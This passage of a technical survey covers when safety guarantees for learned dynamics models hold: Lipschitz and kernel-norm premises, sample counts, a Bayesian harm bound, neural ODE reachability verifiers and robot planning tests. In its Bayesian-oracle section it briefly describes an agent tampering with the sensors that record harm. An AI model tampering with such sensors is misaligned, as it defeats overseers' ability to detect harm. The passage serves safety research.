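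Data can't supply that number. For any two measured states, the Lipschitz constant L is at least the change in f divided by the distance between them. The largest such ratio is therefore a lower bound on L, and more data can only raise it. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, states that nobody can estimate an upper bound without sampling every point, and proves that a lower confidence bound converges to the true constant as the number of samples grows. Convergence doesn't show when the estimate is close enough, because an estimate can stop rising either when it has reached L or when no samples have yet come from the steepest part of the function.

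*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) shows that n random samples fail to give a good enough estimate of a function's Lipschitz constant with probability at most 3exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)), where d is the number of variables, δ sets the tolerance and κ depends on d. With δ = 0.1, the required number of samples is of order 10³/κ for two variables and 10¹¹/κ for six. The theorem also needs an assumption about the function, and the bump argument shows that some such assumption is necessary. Knuth and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant statistically for their robots, but their confidence level is valid only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

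### Counting the data

Suppose an engineer does know M, and it equals 1 on the unit cube in d dimensions, with distance measured by the largest difference in any one coordinate (the maximum norm). If the model fits the data exactly, every state in the cube must lie within 0.1 of a data point to guarantee ε ≤ 0.1.

The states within 0.1 of a data point form a cube with side 0.2 and volume 0.2^d. Covering the unit cube therefore takes at least 5^d data points, and a regular grid with five points along each axis covers it with exactly that many. With fewer points, some state lies more than 0.1 from all the data, and the fooling function has a mismatch above 0.1 there.

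| Variables d | Points for ε ≤ 0.1 | Points for ε ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 1,000,000 |
| 26 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 10²⁶ |

At a million measurements per second, the 26-variable case would take about 47,000 years for ε ≤ 0.1. Systems of that size are not unusual, and researchers have verified one using a compressed model. If the dynamics also depend on control inputs, the inputs count as extra dimensions.

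Random testing has the same difficulty. A bump of height 0.1 with slope 1 fills a cube of side 0.2, so one random test hits a bump away from the edges with probability 5^(−d). A theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) implies that n tests find such a bump with probability 1 − (1 − 5^(−d))ⁿ. For six variables, a 99% chance of finding it takes about 72,000 tests. For 26 variables, a billion tests have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it.

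Smoother f and g require fewer data points. When the derivatives up to order s have known bounds, the best achievable error from N samples falls like N^(−s/d), so halving the error takes 2^(d/s) times as much data. In 26 dimensions, that factor is 67 million for s = 1 but only about 90 for s = 4. These rates omit constants that depend on d, so they describe how quickly the error eventually falls but not how much data is needed before it starts to.

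Krieg and Ullrich describe a result that shows how much the constants can matter. For functions on the unit cube whose values and partial derivatives of every order are at most 1 in size, any method that guarantees an error below 1 everywhere still needs at least 2^(d/2) samples when d is even. This is a very weak demand, since always answering zero guarantees an error of at most 1. The proof constructs a family of functions from products of sums such as (x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄). The family has 2^(d/2) independent coefficients, so with fewer samples than that, some function in the family is zero at every sample point but not everywhere. This function is a polynomial that is linear in each variable, unlike the narrow bumps above.

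The theorem requires about 10¹⁵ samples for 100 variables but only 8,192 for 26, so the sample count alone does not rule out 26 variables. Whether finite data can suffice for 26 variables therefore depends on how much smoothness we can justifiably assume, and a bound on higher derivatives is no easier to confirm from data than a bound on the slope.

### A known bound on a kernel norm

Many safe-learning methods make a different regularity assumption. They model the unknown function with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each state x. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows away from it. The Gaussian process depends on a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's value at one state should influence the prediction at another. Each kernel defines a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space,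 and assigns each one a norm. For the usual kernels, functions that oscillate quickly have large norms.

If the norm of f is at most a known number B, then with high probability the error at every x is at most βσ(x), where β equals B plus a term for measurement noise. The function need not be random or typical. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which applies the method to tuning robots, notes that an adversary could have chosen it, provided that its norm is bounded, but the guarantee does depend on B being a valid bound.

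Without noise, one can see exactly what B contributes. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the bound

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) · √(‖f‖² − ‖s‖²).

Here s is the function of smallest norm that passes through the data, and P(x) depends only on the kernel and the positions of the data points. The square root measures the part of f's norm that the data do not account for, which is the part available for a bump between the data points. Since f also passes through the data, its norm is at least that of s. So the data again give a lower bound on the norm in the premise, but in general no upper bound.

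In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) looked for another way to obtain B. They reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, including one that treats it as an energy with a penalty for high frequencies. These descriptions give good intuitions, but they found no way to turn realistic prior knowledge into a numerical upper bound in non-trivial cases. Choosing a very large B to be safe doesn't solve the problem, because the uncertainty becomes so wide that the algorithm can get stuck. It is also unclear what counts as very large. In addition, a kernel with the wrong length scale may generate a space that doesn't contain f.

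They also measured what happens when B is wrong, using SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for a system's best setting while trying to avoid unsafe ones. With the true norm and a permitted failure probability of 1%, none of 10,000 runs tried an unsafe setting. The number rose to 1,338 with an understated norm of 2.5, and to 2,862 when the experimenters replaced the whole factor β with 2, a shortcut that earlier implementations had used. The rates come from a single synthetic function and don't carry over to other problems, but they show that a wrong B can cause violations. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of such algorithms in practice while they rely on this bound.

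Fiedler and colleagues propose using a Lipschitz bound instead. If a noisy measurement at x is y, the noise is at most η and the slope is at most L, then the value at any x′ is at least y − η − L|x − x′|. The algorithm may try x′ only if this lower bound clears the safety threshold. Data can't confirm L any more than they can confirm B. The argument for L is that it has a physical meaning, a limit on how sensitive the system is to a change of setting, so an engineer may have grounds for a value.

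*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) both try to estimate the kernel norm from data. The 2025 paper also gives statistical guarantees for the estimate and tests the method on a real inverted pendulum. These methods don't contradict the bump argument, because they add a premise. Wenzel and colleagues, including Tokmak, class both methods as assuming that the unknown function is random, and consider this unsuitable for many control problems, where there is a single fixed function to learn.

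Their own method samples f on finer and finer grids and records the norm of s each time. The norm rises toward the true value at a rate that a theorem links to the smoothness of f, so they fit a curve to the rise and extrapolate. On test functions with known norms, the estimates were accurate to within about half a percent. The paper describes its second estimate as always an upper bound on the true norm, but in one reported case it is slightly too low (4.49873 against a true 4.49880), so even a very accurate estimate may not be a bound. Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that using finitely many points makes the algorithms partly heuristic. The method also requires noise-free measurements, a smoother f than the kernel alone requires, and dense grids, which limit it to a few dimensions.

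### What extra structure buys

The 5^d count applies to a function that may depend on all its variables in any way the slope limit allows. Real systems usually have more structure, and Krieg and Ullrich conclude that assumptions about structure are often better suited to high dimensions than assumptions about smoothness.

A system with 26 variables may in practice visit only states on or near a two-dimensional surface. If the surface isn't too folded, covering it takes a number of points comparable to the 25 for a square, rather than 10¹⁸. This low intrinsic dimension is probably the best explanation for why learned models of large systems work at all. But a guarantee that relies on it must also assume that the system stays near the surface under every policy and disturbance the guarantee covers. Data from the surface don't bound the mismatch elsewhere, and a new controller may take the system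 there.

Knuth and colleagues enforce this condition rather than assume it. Their planner lets the robot aim only for states at least ε inside the region around the data, so the mismatch in one step can't carry the robot outside that region. But the method requires at least as many controls as state variables, and the robot can't go anywhere the data don't cover.

Known physics can further reduce the number of measurements needed. The oscillator's equation dq/dt = v holds by the definition of velocity and requires no data. If the other equation is linear in q and v, two exact measurements at suitable states determine both coefficients. A linear law in 26 variables requires only 26 measurements. These counts assume that the law is linear at every state, but springs that obey a linear law for small movements stiffen when stretched far enough. Measurements can refute linearity but can't confirm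 it outside the states they cover. Physics is also the most natural source for a Lipschitz constant, since an engineer who knows the stiffness of a spring and the drag on a weight can bound how quickly the acceleration changes.

In a modular system, each variable's rate of change depends on only a few others. If each of 26 rates depends on two known variables, the experimenter has to cover 26 squares with 25 points each, or at most 650 measurements, for the same guarantee of 0.1. Krieg and Ullrich collect theorems for related cases, such as functions that are sums of terms with a few variables each, or functions in which most variables matter little. Many of these theorems control only the average error, while the Grönwall bound needs the largest error along the trajectory. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) gives one exception, showing that a guarantee on the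 largest error can avoid exponential growth in the number of measurements when the function is a product of one-variable functions. All of these results assume that the omitted interactions are absent or weak everywhere. Two parts of a machine that affect each other only when both are hot would violate this assumption in one corner of the state space, where there may be no data.

A weaker guarantee covers states drawn from a fixed probability distribution rather than every state. If N independent states from that distribution all show a mismatch below 0.1, then, with 95% confidence, the share of states with a mismatch of 0.1 or more is at most about 3/N. For example, 300 such tests limit the share to about 1%. This bound doesn't depend on the number of variables or require any assumption about smoothness.

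The gain comes from ignoring bumps that occupy little probability. In learning theory, *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) similarly replaces the Lipschitz constant, which a single pair of points can make arbitrarily large, with an average. Random sampling is essential to the gain. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (2013) proves that, with a fixed set of sample points, guaranteeing an accurate estimate of even the average of a Lipschitz function takes a number of samples exponential in d. With N random samples, the typical error in estimating an average falls like 1/√N in any dimension.

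A fixed distribution is a strong assumption for an AI system, though, because the system's own choices determine which states come next. The states along one trajectory also aren't independent, so each test would have to be a separate run, or the theory would have to account for the dependence. The permitted share of bad states must be very small if the horizon is long. For 99% safety over a million steps, the formula (1 − p)ⁿ required p near 10⁻⁸. Supporting that value this way takes about 300 million independent tests with no failures, which is still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

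### The counterpart for Bayesian world models

A world model can also be a set of competing theories, each with a probability. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what such a model can guarantee about a proposed action when nobody knows which theory is true. They start with a countable list of theories and give each a prior weight. Bayes' rule then updates the weights in proportion to how well each theory predicted the data. Each theory also gives a probability that a given action causes harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which discusses a "Scientist AI" as a safer path, cites this paper.

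Averaging these probabilities isn't safe, because the true theory may be in the minority. So the method listens to the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. Rank the theories by their current weight, and keep a theory if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The main theorem is that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

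true probability of harm ≤ largest probability of harm among the kept theories.

The proof uses the fact that, if the data come from the true theory, the inverse of that theory's weight never increases on average. The probability that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, which is more than α. In that case the true theory always passes the test, because the combined weight of all theories is 1, and the maximum over the kept theories includes it.

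The theorem doesn't require independent data or a fixed distribution, which makes it attractive for agents that change their own circumstances. For independent data, the paper proves a simpler bound without α. After enough observations, this bound needs only the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability, but the result doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

Both results require the true theory to have positive prior weight, an assumption that plays the same role as the smoothness premise in the nearest-sample bound. Suppose the list contains a theory f and a second theory that matches f except for a bump between the data points. Both predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value until an observation lands on the bump. A Lipschitz premise excludes bumps that are too steep, and a prior may exclude them or give them little weight,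 but both are assumptions rather than conclusions drawn from the data.

The premise is more flexible than a slope limit, since theories on the list can contain jumps, thresholds or anything else. It is also more demanding in one respect, because a countable list can't give positive weight to every value of a continuous quantity. If the oscillator's damping could be any number between 0 and 1, almost all values have weight zero. The paper notes that convergence to the truth becomes a delicate problem for uncountable sets of theories. The theorem assumes only that the true theory's weight is positive, but a user who wants a particular δ has to choose α below δ times that weight. This requires a numerical lower bound on the prior weight of an unknown theory, just as the nearest-sample bound requires a numerical value for M.

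That number depends on the dimension. Suppose each of the 5^d cells from before either contains a harmful bump or doesn't, and all combinations are equally likely. With two variables there are about 34 million theories, so the true one has prior weight 3 × 10⁻⁸. With six variables its weight is about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰⁴. When α is small enough for the guarantee, the method keeps every theory that the data haven't excluded, including one with a bump in each unmeasured cell. It therefore forbids any action that leads to an unmeasured cell, and needs as much data as the nearest-sample bound requires. A prior that favours simple theories can avoid this, but only under the assumption that the world is simple in the language the theories are written in.

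Bengio and colleagues describe a pair of theories of this kind that matters more for AI than bumps do. One predicts when harm occurs, and the other predicts when the system's sensors record harm. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit equally well, however much data there is. If α is small enough, the method keeps both, so it can still reject an action that would tamper with the sensors.

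The paper tested the method on a toy problem with ten possible actions and 1,024 possible reward rules, where too high a reward sets off an explosion. The true rule was drawn from the prior, so the theorem's premise held by construction. For a 99% guarantee, α has to be around 10⁻⁵. At the lowest values tested, the method rejected almost every action, and there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At middle values it did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. So even when the premise is true, the theorem can give a safe system that does almost nothing, and the paper lists limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

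It lists the premise as another. A complete theory of the evidence would generally be too large to compute with, and the paper suggests looking for bounds that need only partial explanations. Such bounds might not require any single theory on the list to be right about everything.

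## Computer proofs about neural ODEs

A verifier for a neural ODE can prove Premise A, that the model stays out of the unsafe region, for every solution of dx/dt = g(x) that starts in a chosen set. It needs no data, because the weights of g define the equation.

### Enclosing the reachable set

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, set out a procedure that applies to any smooth system built from standard functions. The state advances by a fixed formula, such as one step of a numerical solver. For a neural ODE whose hidden units apply the S-shaped function tanh, each step works as follows:

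1. Take a set that contains every state the model can currently be in. At the start, this is the set of allowed starting states.
2. For each hidden unit, compute the range of inputs it can receive from states in that set.
3. Replace tanh on that range with a polynomial, and compute a number r such that the two differ by at most r anywhere in the range.
4. Push the whole set through the resulting polynomial formula, and enlarge the result to cover the errors r.
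5. Simplify the description of the new set, enlarging it again if necessary, and repeat.

Soundness follows by induction. If the set at one step contains every state the model can be in, the enlargements ensure that the next set does too. The program returns PROVEN when no set touches the unsafe region and UNKNOWN otherwise.

The proof covers the solver's formula, which differs slightly from the differential equation. Xie and Alanwar's solver has an error of order h⁵ per time step, where h is the step length. Adding a rigorous bound on this error in step 4 would extend the proof to the differential equation at the end of each time step. The times in between would need a separate enclosure.

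### The wrapping effect

The computed sets tend to grow with the horizon. For example, in the coordinates q and w = v + γq, the motion of the weight on a spring is a rotation with uniform shrinking, so a short step turns a square of states into a slightly smaller, slightly tilted square. A tool that describes every set as a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes has to enclose the tilted square in a larger upright rectangle, whose corners contain states the system cannot reach. The next step rotates those corners too, and the tool has to enclose them as well. This build-up of unreachable states is called the wrapping effect.

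With very short steps, the rectangle's width grows like e^((1 − γ)t). Over one full swing, the true set shrinks to about 53% of its width, while the rectangle grows by a factor of 286. In the earlier example, the rectangle reaches the spring's breaking point of 1.5 after about 3.4 time units, so the tool returns UNKNOWN for a horizon of ten, even though the true position never exceeds 1.12. Longer steps reduce the wrapping because the tool encloses the set less often, but with steps of 0.1 the rectangle still grows by a factor of 158 per swing.

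Many tools therefore use zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding a list of vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. A square is a zonotope with two vectors, and rotating it only rotates the vectors, so a linear law causes no wrapping. A nonlinear network causes some, because each step adds vectors to cover new errors. The tool must occasionally merge vectors to keep the list manageable, which enlarges the set. Xie and Alanwar use polynomial zonotopes, which can also describe curved sets.

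Wrapping was a serious problem for early work on neural-network controllers. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that errors often compounded quickly when researchers computed reachable sets for the controller and the machine separately and then combined them.

Large sets also make step 3 harder. Most tools use a Taylor polynomial, which is very accurate near the centre of the range. The Taylor series of tanh around zero converges only for inputs within π/2 (about 1.57) of zero, so on a wider range, raising the degree eventually makes the approximation worse. Xie and Alanwar prove that for functions like this, a Taylor method of any degree can certify sets only up to a certain width. They use Chebyshev polynomials instead, which fit the whole range and have no such limit. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, the degree-10 Taylor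 enclosure is 30 million times wider than necessary, and the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times wider. In tests with neural controllers, switching to Chebyshev polynomials changed some results from UNKNOWN to PROVEN.

This improvement is recent. Xie and Alanwar write that in the last five years, every tool entered in the nonlinear category of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification software, used Taylor expansions.

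### Sizes, horizons and run times

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe their tool, NNVODE, as the first deterministic verifier for a general class of neural ODEs. It uses zonotopes for nonlinear networks and another family of sets, star sets, for linear ones. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared it with three other tools on a desktop computer, with a limit of two hours per problem. The longest horizons they tried for each model gave these run times, in seconds:

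| Model | Horizon (s) | NNVODE | JuliaReach | GoTube | Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 10 | 7–8 | 7–10 | no result | 4 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 10 | 46–47 | 42–59 | 106–107 | timeout |
| Fixed-point attractor | 10 | 7.5 | 28 | 140 | timeout |
| Cart balancing a pole | 2 | 835 | 36 | 3,066 | timeout |

The nonlinear spiral has two state variables and a network with ten hidden units. NNVODE took 14 minutes to analyze two seconds of the cart's motion, even though the cart's starting state was uncertain by only 0.0001. The comparison between tools is rough, because Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried only about three to five settings per tool and say they are not experts in all the tools.

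Run time rises quickly with the number of state variables. For models of a damped oscillator, NNVODE's fastest method took 34 seconds with two variables, 146 seconds with three and 441 seconds with four. Its other three methods timed out with four variables. In a separate scaling test on networks with two to five state variables, run times ranged from 3 seconds to 20 minutes.

Proofs scale much further for linear neural ODEs. One image classifier in the same paper contains a linear neural ODE with 2,704 state variables. NNVODE proved that small changes to the pixels could not alter the classification of any of the 50 test images. For the largest change to the whole image, this took about half an hour per image. The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of a proof unless one also knows how nonlinear the network is.

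A learned model can also be harder to verify than the equations it approximates. In the cruise-control example, verification took 15 seconds with the original equations, less than a second with the linear neural ODE and nearly 17 minutes with the nonlinear one.

The networks in the scaling test were randomly generated, so they did not model any system. The run times show that proofs about small learned models are feasible, whether or not the models are accurate.

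Speed remains a problem. *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) still attributes the difficulty of verifying neural ODEs to a shortage of suitable tools. Their poster on the same work describes CORA, whose zonotope methods NNVODE uses, and NNV 2.0 as tight but computationally demanding. Their own method computes boxes by replacing the neural ODE with a system of twice the size, which tracks a lower and an upper bound for every variable, so that a single simulation encloses the whole set. This is fast, but boxes are prone to wrapping. For the oscillator in the coordinates above, the basic version of the method gives exactly the rectangle that grows 286-fold per swing. Sayed and colleagues say their method gives up tightness for efficiency, which makes most sense for short horizons or strongly damped systems.

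### Guarantees with a stated confidence

Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*, avoid wrapping by not carrying sets from one step to the next. Their method, Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability, starts from a ball of allowed starting states and asks how far from the central trajectory the others can be at time t:

- Sample starting states at random from the surface of the ball, and simulate each one up to time t. The surface is enough, because trajectories cannot cross and the furthest state must come from it.
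- From each sample, use gradient descent to look for nearby starting states that end up further away.
- Use a Lipschitz constant to draw a cap around each sample, small enough that no start inside it can end up more than μ times as far away as the furthest state found so far.
- Stop when the probability that some cap contains the worst starting state is at least 1 − γ.

An ellipsoid with μ times the largest distance found then contains the reachable set with confidence 1 − γ. (The published pseudocode leaves out the factor μ, although the discussion includes it. A program that followed the pseudocode literally could return sets that are too small, which is a reminder that a computer proof also depends on the verifier's code.)

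The calculation for each time starts again from time zero, so enclosure errors do not accumulate. However, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each cap's radius is a tenth of the ball's, the paper's asymptotic bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 100 with each extra variable.

Gruenbacher and colleagues apply the confidence 1 − γ to the whole sequence of sets, but their proof treats each time point separately. Since the method draws fresh samples for each one, the proof supports a confidence of only (1 − γ)ᵏ for all k time points together. With γ = 0.01 and k = 1,000, this is about 0.004%. The number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/γ, so setting γ to 10⁻⁵ restores 99% confidence for the whole sequence with about 2.5 times as many samples.

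The confidence accounts for the chance that the random search missed the worst starting state. It doesn't account for the chance that the neural ODE is a poor model, so 99% confidence is not a 99% probability that the real system is safe.

The 2020 paper contains theory but no benchmarks. The same group later implemented an improved version as GoTube, the tool in the table above. *TubeDAgger* (2025), which uses GoTube to bound the states that a learned expert policy visits, says that GoTube replaces the guaranteed Lipschitz bound with a statistical one, so its confidence also depends on how well the samples capture the steepest parts of the solution. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say GoTube can handle longer time horizons than most tools, but they do not count its results as formal guarantees. In their tests it usually produced the largest sets, even though the method avoids wrapping. They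 ran it with μ = 1.5, which allows an ellipsoid up to 1.5 times as wide as the tightest one, and this may account for part of the difference.

### Certifying the mismatch when the equations are known

If f has a formula, a computer can also prove a bound on the mismatch ε. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe did this with a solver that reasons about the nonlinear formulas directly, which becomes very slow for larger networks. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, found a faster way, which replaces f with simple linear approximations. They divide the region into boxes and treat each one as follows:

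1. Compute f and its slopes at the centre of the box. These define a linear approximation to f.
2. Use a bound on the second derivatives of f to compute the remainder, a limit on how far f can depart from the linear approximation anywhere in the box.
3. Have a network verifier search the box for a state where the network's output could be more than ε from f, given the remainder.
4. If there is no such state, the bound ε holds throughout the box.
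5. If the verifier finds one, evaluate f and the network there. If they really differ by more than ε, the bound is false. Otherwise the remainder was too large, so split the box in two and repeat.

One of their examples is a simplified jet engine, with x and y both between −1 and 1:

dx/dt = −y − 1.5x² − 0.5x³ − 0.1
dy/dt = 3x − y

The second equation is linear and has no remainder. The first is nonlinear only in x, so the boxes can be strips that are narrow in x and cover the whole range of y. Its second derivative is at most 6 in absolute value, so a strip of half-width δ has a remainder of at most 3δ². Sixteen strips are enough to keep this below 0.012, the bound that Mathiesen and colleagues certified. The full check needs finer strips, because the network's own error also counts toward the 0.012.

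The results below are for networks with three hidden layers of 64 units:

| System | Variables | Certified ε | Time (s) | Older solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.007 | 0.6 | 459 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 0.012 | 19 | over 1 hour |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 0.25 | 49 | over 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 0.06 | 69 | over 1 hour |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | not listed | 95 | over 1 hour |

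The spacecraft's seven variables are five states and two control inputs. The paper's appendix lists a certified ε for every other system in this comparison but not for the spacecraft, so it is hard to judge how useful the largest result is.

The certified ε then limits a disturbance added to the network, as in the method of Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, though here the limit applies to each coordinate. A reachability tool can include that disturbance in its sets at every step. In this setting, Premise B is a theorem about the equations.

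Errors can grow with time even when ε is certified. For the jet-engine equations, L is 5.5 when distance is measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. With ε = 0.012, the Grönwall bound reaches 0.1 after only 0.7 time units. Tracking the sets directly may do better, since it can account for directions in which the engine damps errors.

Mathiesen and colleagues also certified predictions of whole trajectories. They trained a network to predict 50 steps of a two-variable system with an exact solution, and tested whether every predicted state was within 0.1 of the true one. The mean squared error on validation data was only 0.002, but the verifier found two starting states near a corner of the region from which some predictions missed by more than 0.1. It certified 99.03% of the region in under three minutes. A designer could use the model only in the certified part, but would need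 a way to keep the system there.

Verification takes far more computation when f is a large network. In another experiment, Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, and then trained a network with 67,000 parameters to imitate it. Proving that the two differed by at most 0.6 took 89 hours and about 3.5 million boxes. The training data consisted of steps of 0.02 time units. If the networks predict one such step, mismatches of 0.6 per step can add up to 6 after ten steps, even without amplification, in a region 60 units wide. The proof bounds only the difference between the two networks, not the error of either relative to the Lorenz equations.

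Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, make a different use of known equations. Their network learns the reachable set itself, as a function V(t, x) that is zero or negative where x belongs to the set. The true V satisfies a differential equation that contains f. A solver proves that the network violates this equation by at most ε₂ anywhere and misses the required values at the final time T by at most ε₁. The error in V is then at most

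ε₁ + ε₂(T − t),

which has no exponential factor. The states where the learned V is below this bound therefore include the whole reachable set. But where V is nearly flat, a small error in its value can move the edge of the set a long way, so the bound on distance may still grow quickly. Solanki and colleagues demonstrate the method on a point mass with a controlled acceleration, which has two state variables, over a horizon of one time unit.

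### Without the equations

The method of Mathiesen and colleagues needs a guaranteed bound on f over each whole box, and they describe three ways to get one. One uses a bound on second derivatives and requires a formula for f. Another, CROWN, works when f is a network whose weights are known. The third combines the value of f at the centre of the box with a Lipschitz constant L, and is the only option for an experimenter who can only measure the system. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that the framework therefore does not strictly need access to f or its derivatives.

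The Lipschitz option requires many more boxes. It allows f to vary by L times the half-width of the box, which is the same as the nearest-sample bound. For the jet engine, with L = 5.5 and ε = 0.012, the half-width can be at most 0.0022. Covering the square takes about 210,000 boxes, each with an exact measurement of f at its centre. Using the remainder from the formula required 16 strips. A system with seven variables and the same range, L and ε would need about 4 × 10¹⁸ measurements.

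The value 5.5 also came from the equations. Without them, the program could still run using the learned network's Lipschitz constant, but the certificate would then assume that the real system changes no more steeply than the model. By the bump argument, no finite set of measurements can confirm that assumption.

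## Experiments that test guarantees against the system being modelled

If experimenters cannot prove a bound on the mismatch between a learned model and the system, they can still derive a guarantee from the model, run the system, and check whether the guarantee holds. In most published tests of this kind, the "real" system is a simulator.

### Planning inside a trusted region

Knuth and colleagues carried out an early test with robots. Their network g predicts the next state from the current state and the control, so ε is the largest error in a single step. The method works as follows:

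1. Train g on recorded steps of the system. Discard data points with unusually large errors, and draw a ball of radius r around each remaining point. Together, the balls form the trusted region.
2. Estimate a Lipschitz constant M for the error f − g over that region, and compute ε from the nearest-sample bound.
3. Plan a path that stays at least ε inside the trusted region and more than ε away from every obstacle.
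4. During the run, measure the state after each step. Then choose the control that would take the model from that state exactly to the next planned state.

The last stage keeps errors from accumulating. At each step, the controller steers the real system from its actual state toward the next planned state, and the system lands within ε of that target. The trajectory error therefore never exceeds ε, however long the plan. The method needs at least as many controls as state variables because the controller has to correct every variable in one step.

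M must also be below 1. Widening the balls by some amount can raise ε by up to M times that amount. If M is 1 or more, ε can grow as fast as the balls do, so the balls may never become wide enough to contain an error of size ε.

### Estimating the Lipschitz constant from maxima

Data give only a lower bound on M, so Knuth and colleagues estimate it using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They draw many batches of random pairs of points from the trusted region and record the steepest slope of the error in each batch. If the batches are large and the slope has an upper limit, these maxima may follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end. They fit this distribution to the maxima and take its upper end as their estimate of M. They then add an allowance, which depends on the quality of the fit, so that the result is at least M with a chosen probability ρ (unrelated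 to the dispersion).

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the fitted curve with the recorded maxima. The method accepts the estimate if the p-value is above 0.05, and in the experiments the p-values were between 0.37 and 0.58. Passing the test is weak support for the estimate, because it means only that the maxima do not clearly contradict the curve. Fitting the curve to the same maxima also makes the test easier to pass. By the bump argument, a narrow bump that the samples miss would not change the curve or the test result.

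The planner needs two more constants, which describe how the network's own output varies with the state. If each of the three estimates is high enough with probability ρ, and the samples are independent, all three are high enough with probability ρ³, or about 93% for ρ = 0.975. Only M involves the real system. The other two could in principle be bounded from the network's weights, but the exact methods available at the time could not handle networks of this size.

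The 93% depends on several conditions:

- The real dynamics are deterministic. With noise, the same input can produce two different outputs, and the measured slope between them is infinite.
- The samples used to estimate M are independent draws from the trusted region.
- The system has at least as many controls as state variables, and the network's prediction is linear in the controls.
- M is below 1.
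- The batches are infinitely large. For finite batches, the stated probability is an approximation of unknown quality.

The baseline in the experiments was a standard planner that used a learned model without checking the trusted region or the feedback condition.

| System | Runs | Bound ε | Worst error | Worst error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable example | 70 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
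| Quadrotor, 6 variables | 100 | 0.134 | 0.011 | 153 |
| Arm, 7 joints | 25 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |
| Arm with obstacles | 20 | 0.111 | 0.107 | not reported |

(For the quadrotor, the paper gives the worst error as 0.011 in the text and 0.008 in a table.)

No run broke its bound. The quadrotor also flew 500 different plans around obstacles without a collision, while the baseline's plan led to a crash. Outside the trusted region, the learned model was so inaccurate that feedback raised the baseline's average error from 4.3 to 10.6.

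In every experiment, the "true" system was software. The quadrotor was a set of equations with six independent controls, whereas a real quadrotor has four rotors. The arm ran in the physics simulator MuJoCo. When the arm had to avoid obstacles, the planner checked for collisions by sampling random poses near the path, which Knuth and colleagues acknowledge can miss some collisions.

The 93% is the probability that the estimated constants are high enough. All hundred quadrotor runs used the same constants, so the absence of violations counts as one test of that probability rather than a hundred. The table covers four trained models, which gives four tests. If the procedure produced valid constants only half the time, it would still have a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding on all four. An estimate of M could also be too low without causing a violation, particularly for the quadrotor, whose worst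 error was less than a tenth of the bound.

The arm also had few samples. Without obstacles, the estimate of M used 275 samples of a function with 14 inputs, seven joint angles and seven controls. If the samples were independent, there would be about a 6% chance that all 275 missed a given part of the trusted region that takes up 1% of its volume. The samples appear to be a tenth of a data set of expert motions and random variations around them. If so, they were not quite independent, because neighbouring points on one motion resemble each other.

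### Fewer controls than state variables

Most robots have fewer controls than state variables. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021) handle such robots in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* by using contraction. They train a network for the dynamics, then learn a way of measuring distance in which a feedback controller pulls the model's state toward any planned path. The real system needs only enough control to return to the path gradually, rather than in one step. The planner computes a tube around each path that should contain the true trajectory, and rejects the path if the tube touches an obstacle or leaves the trusted region.

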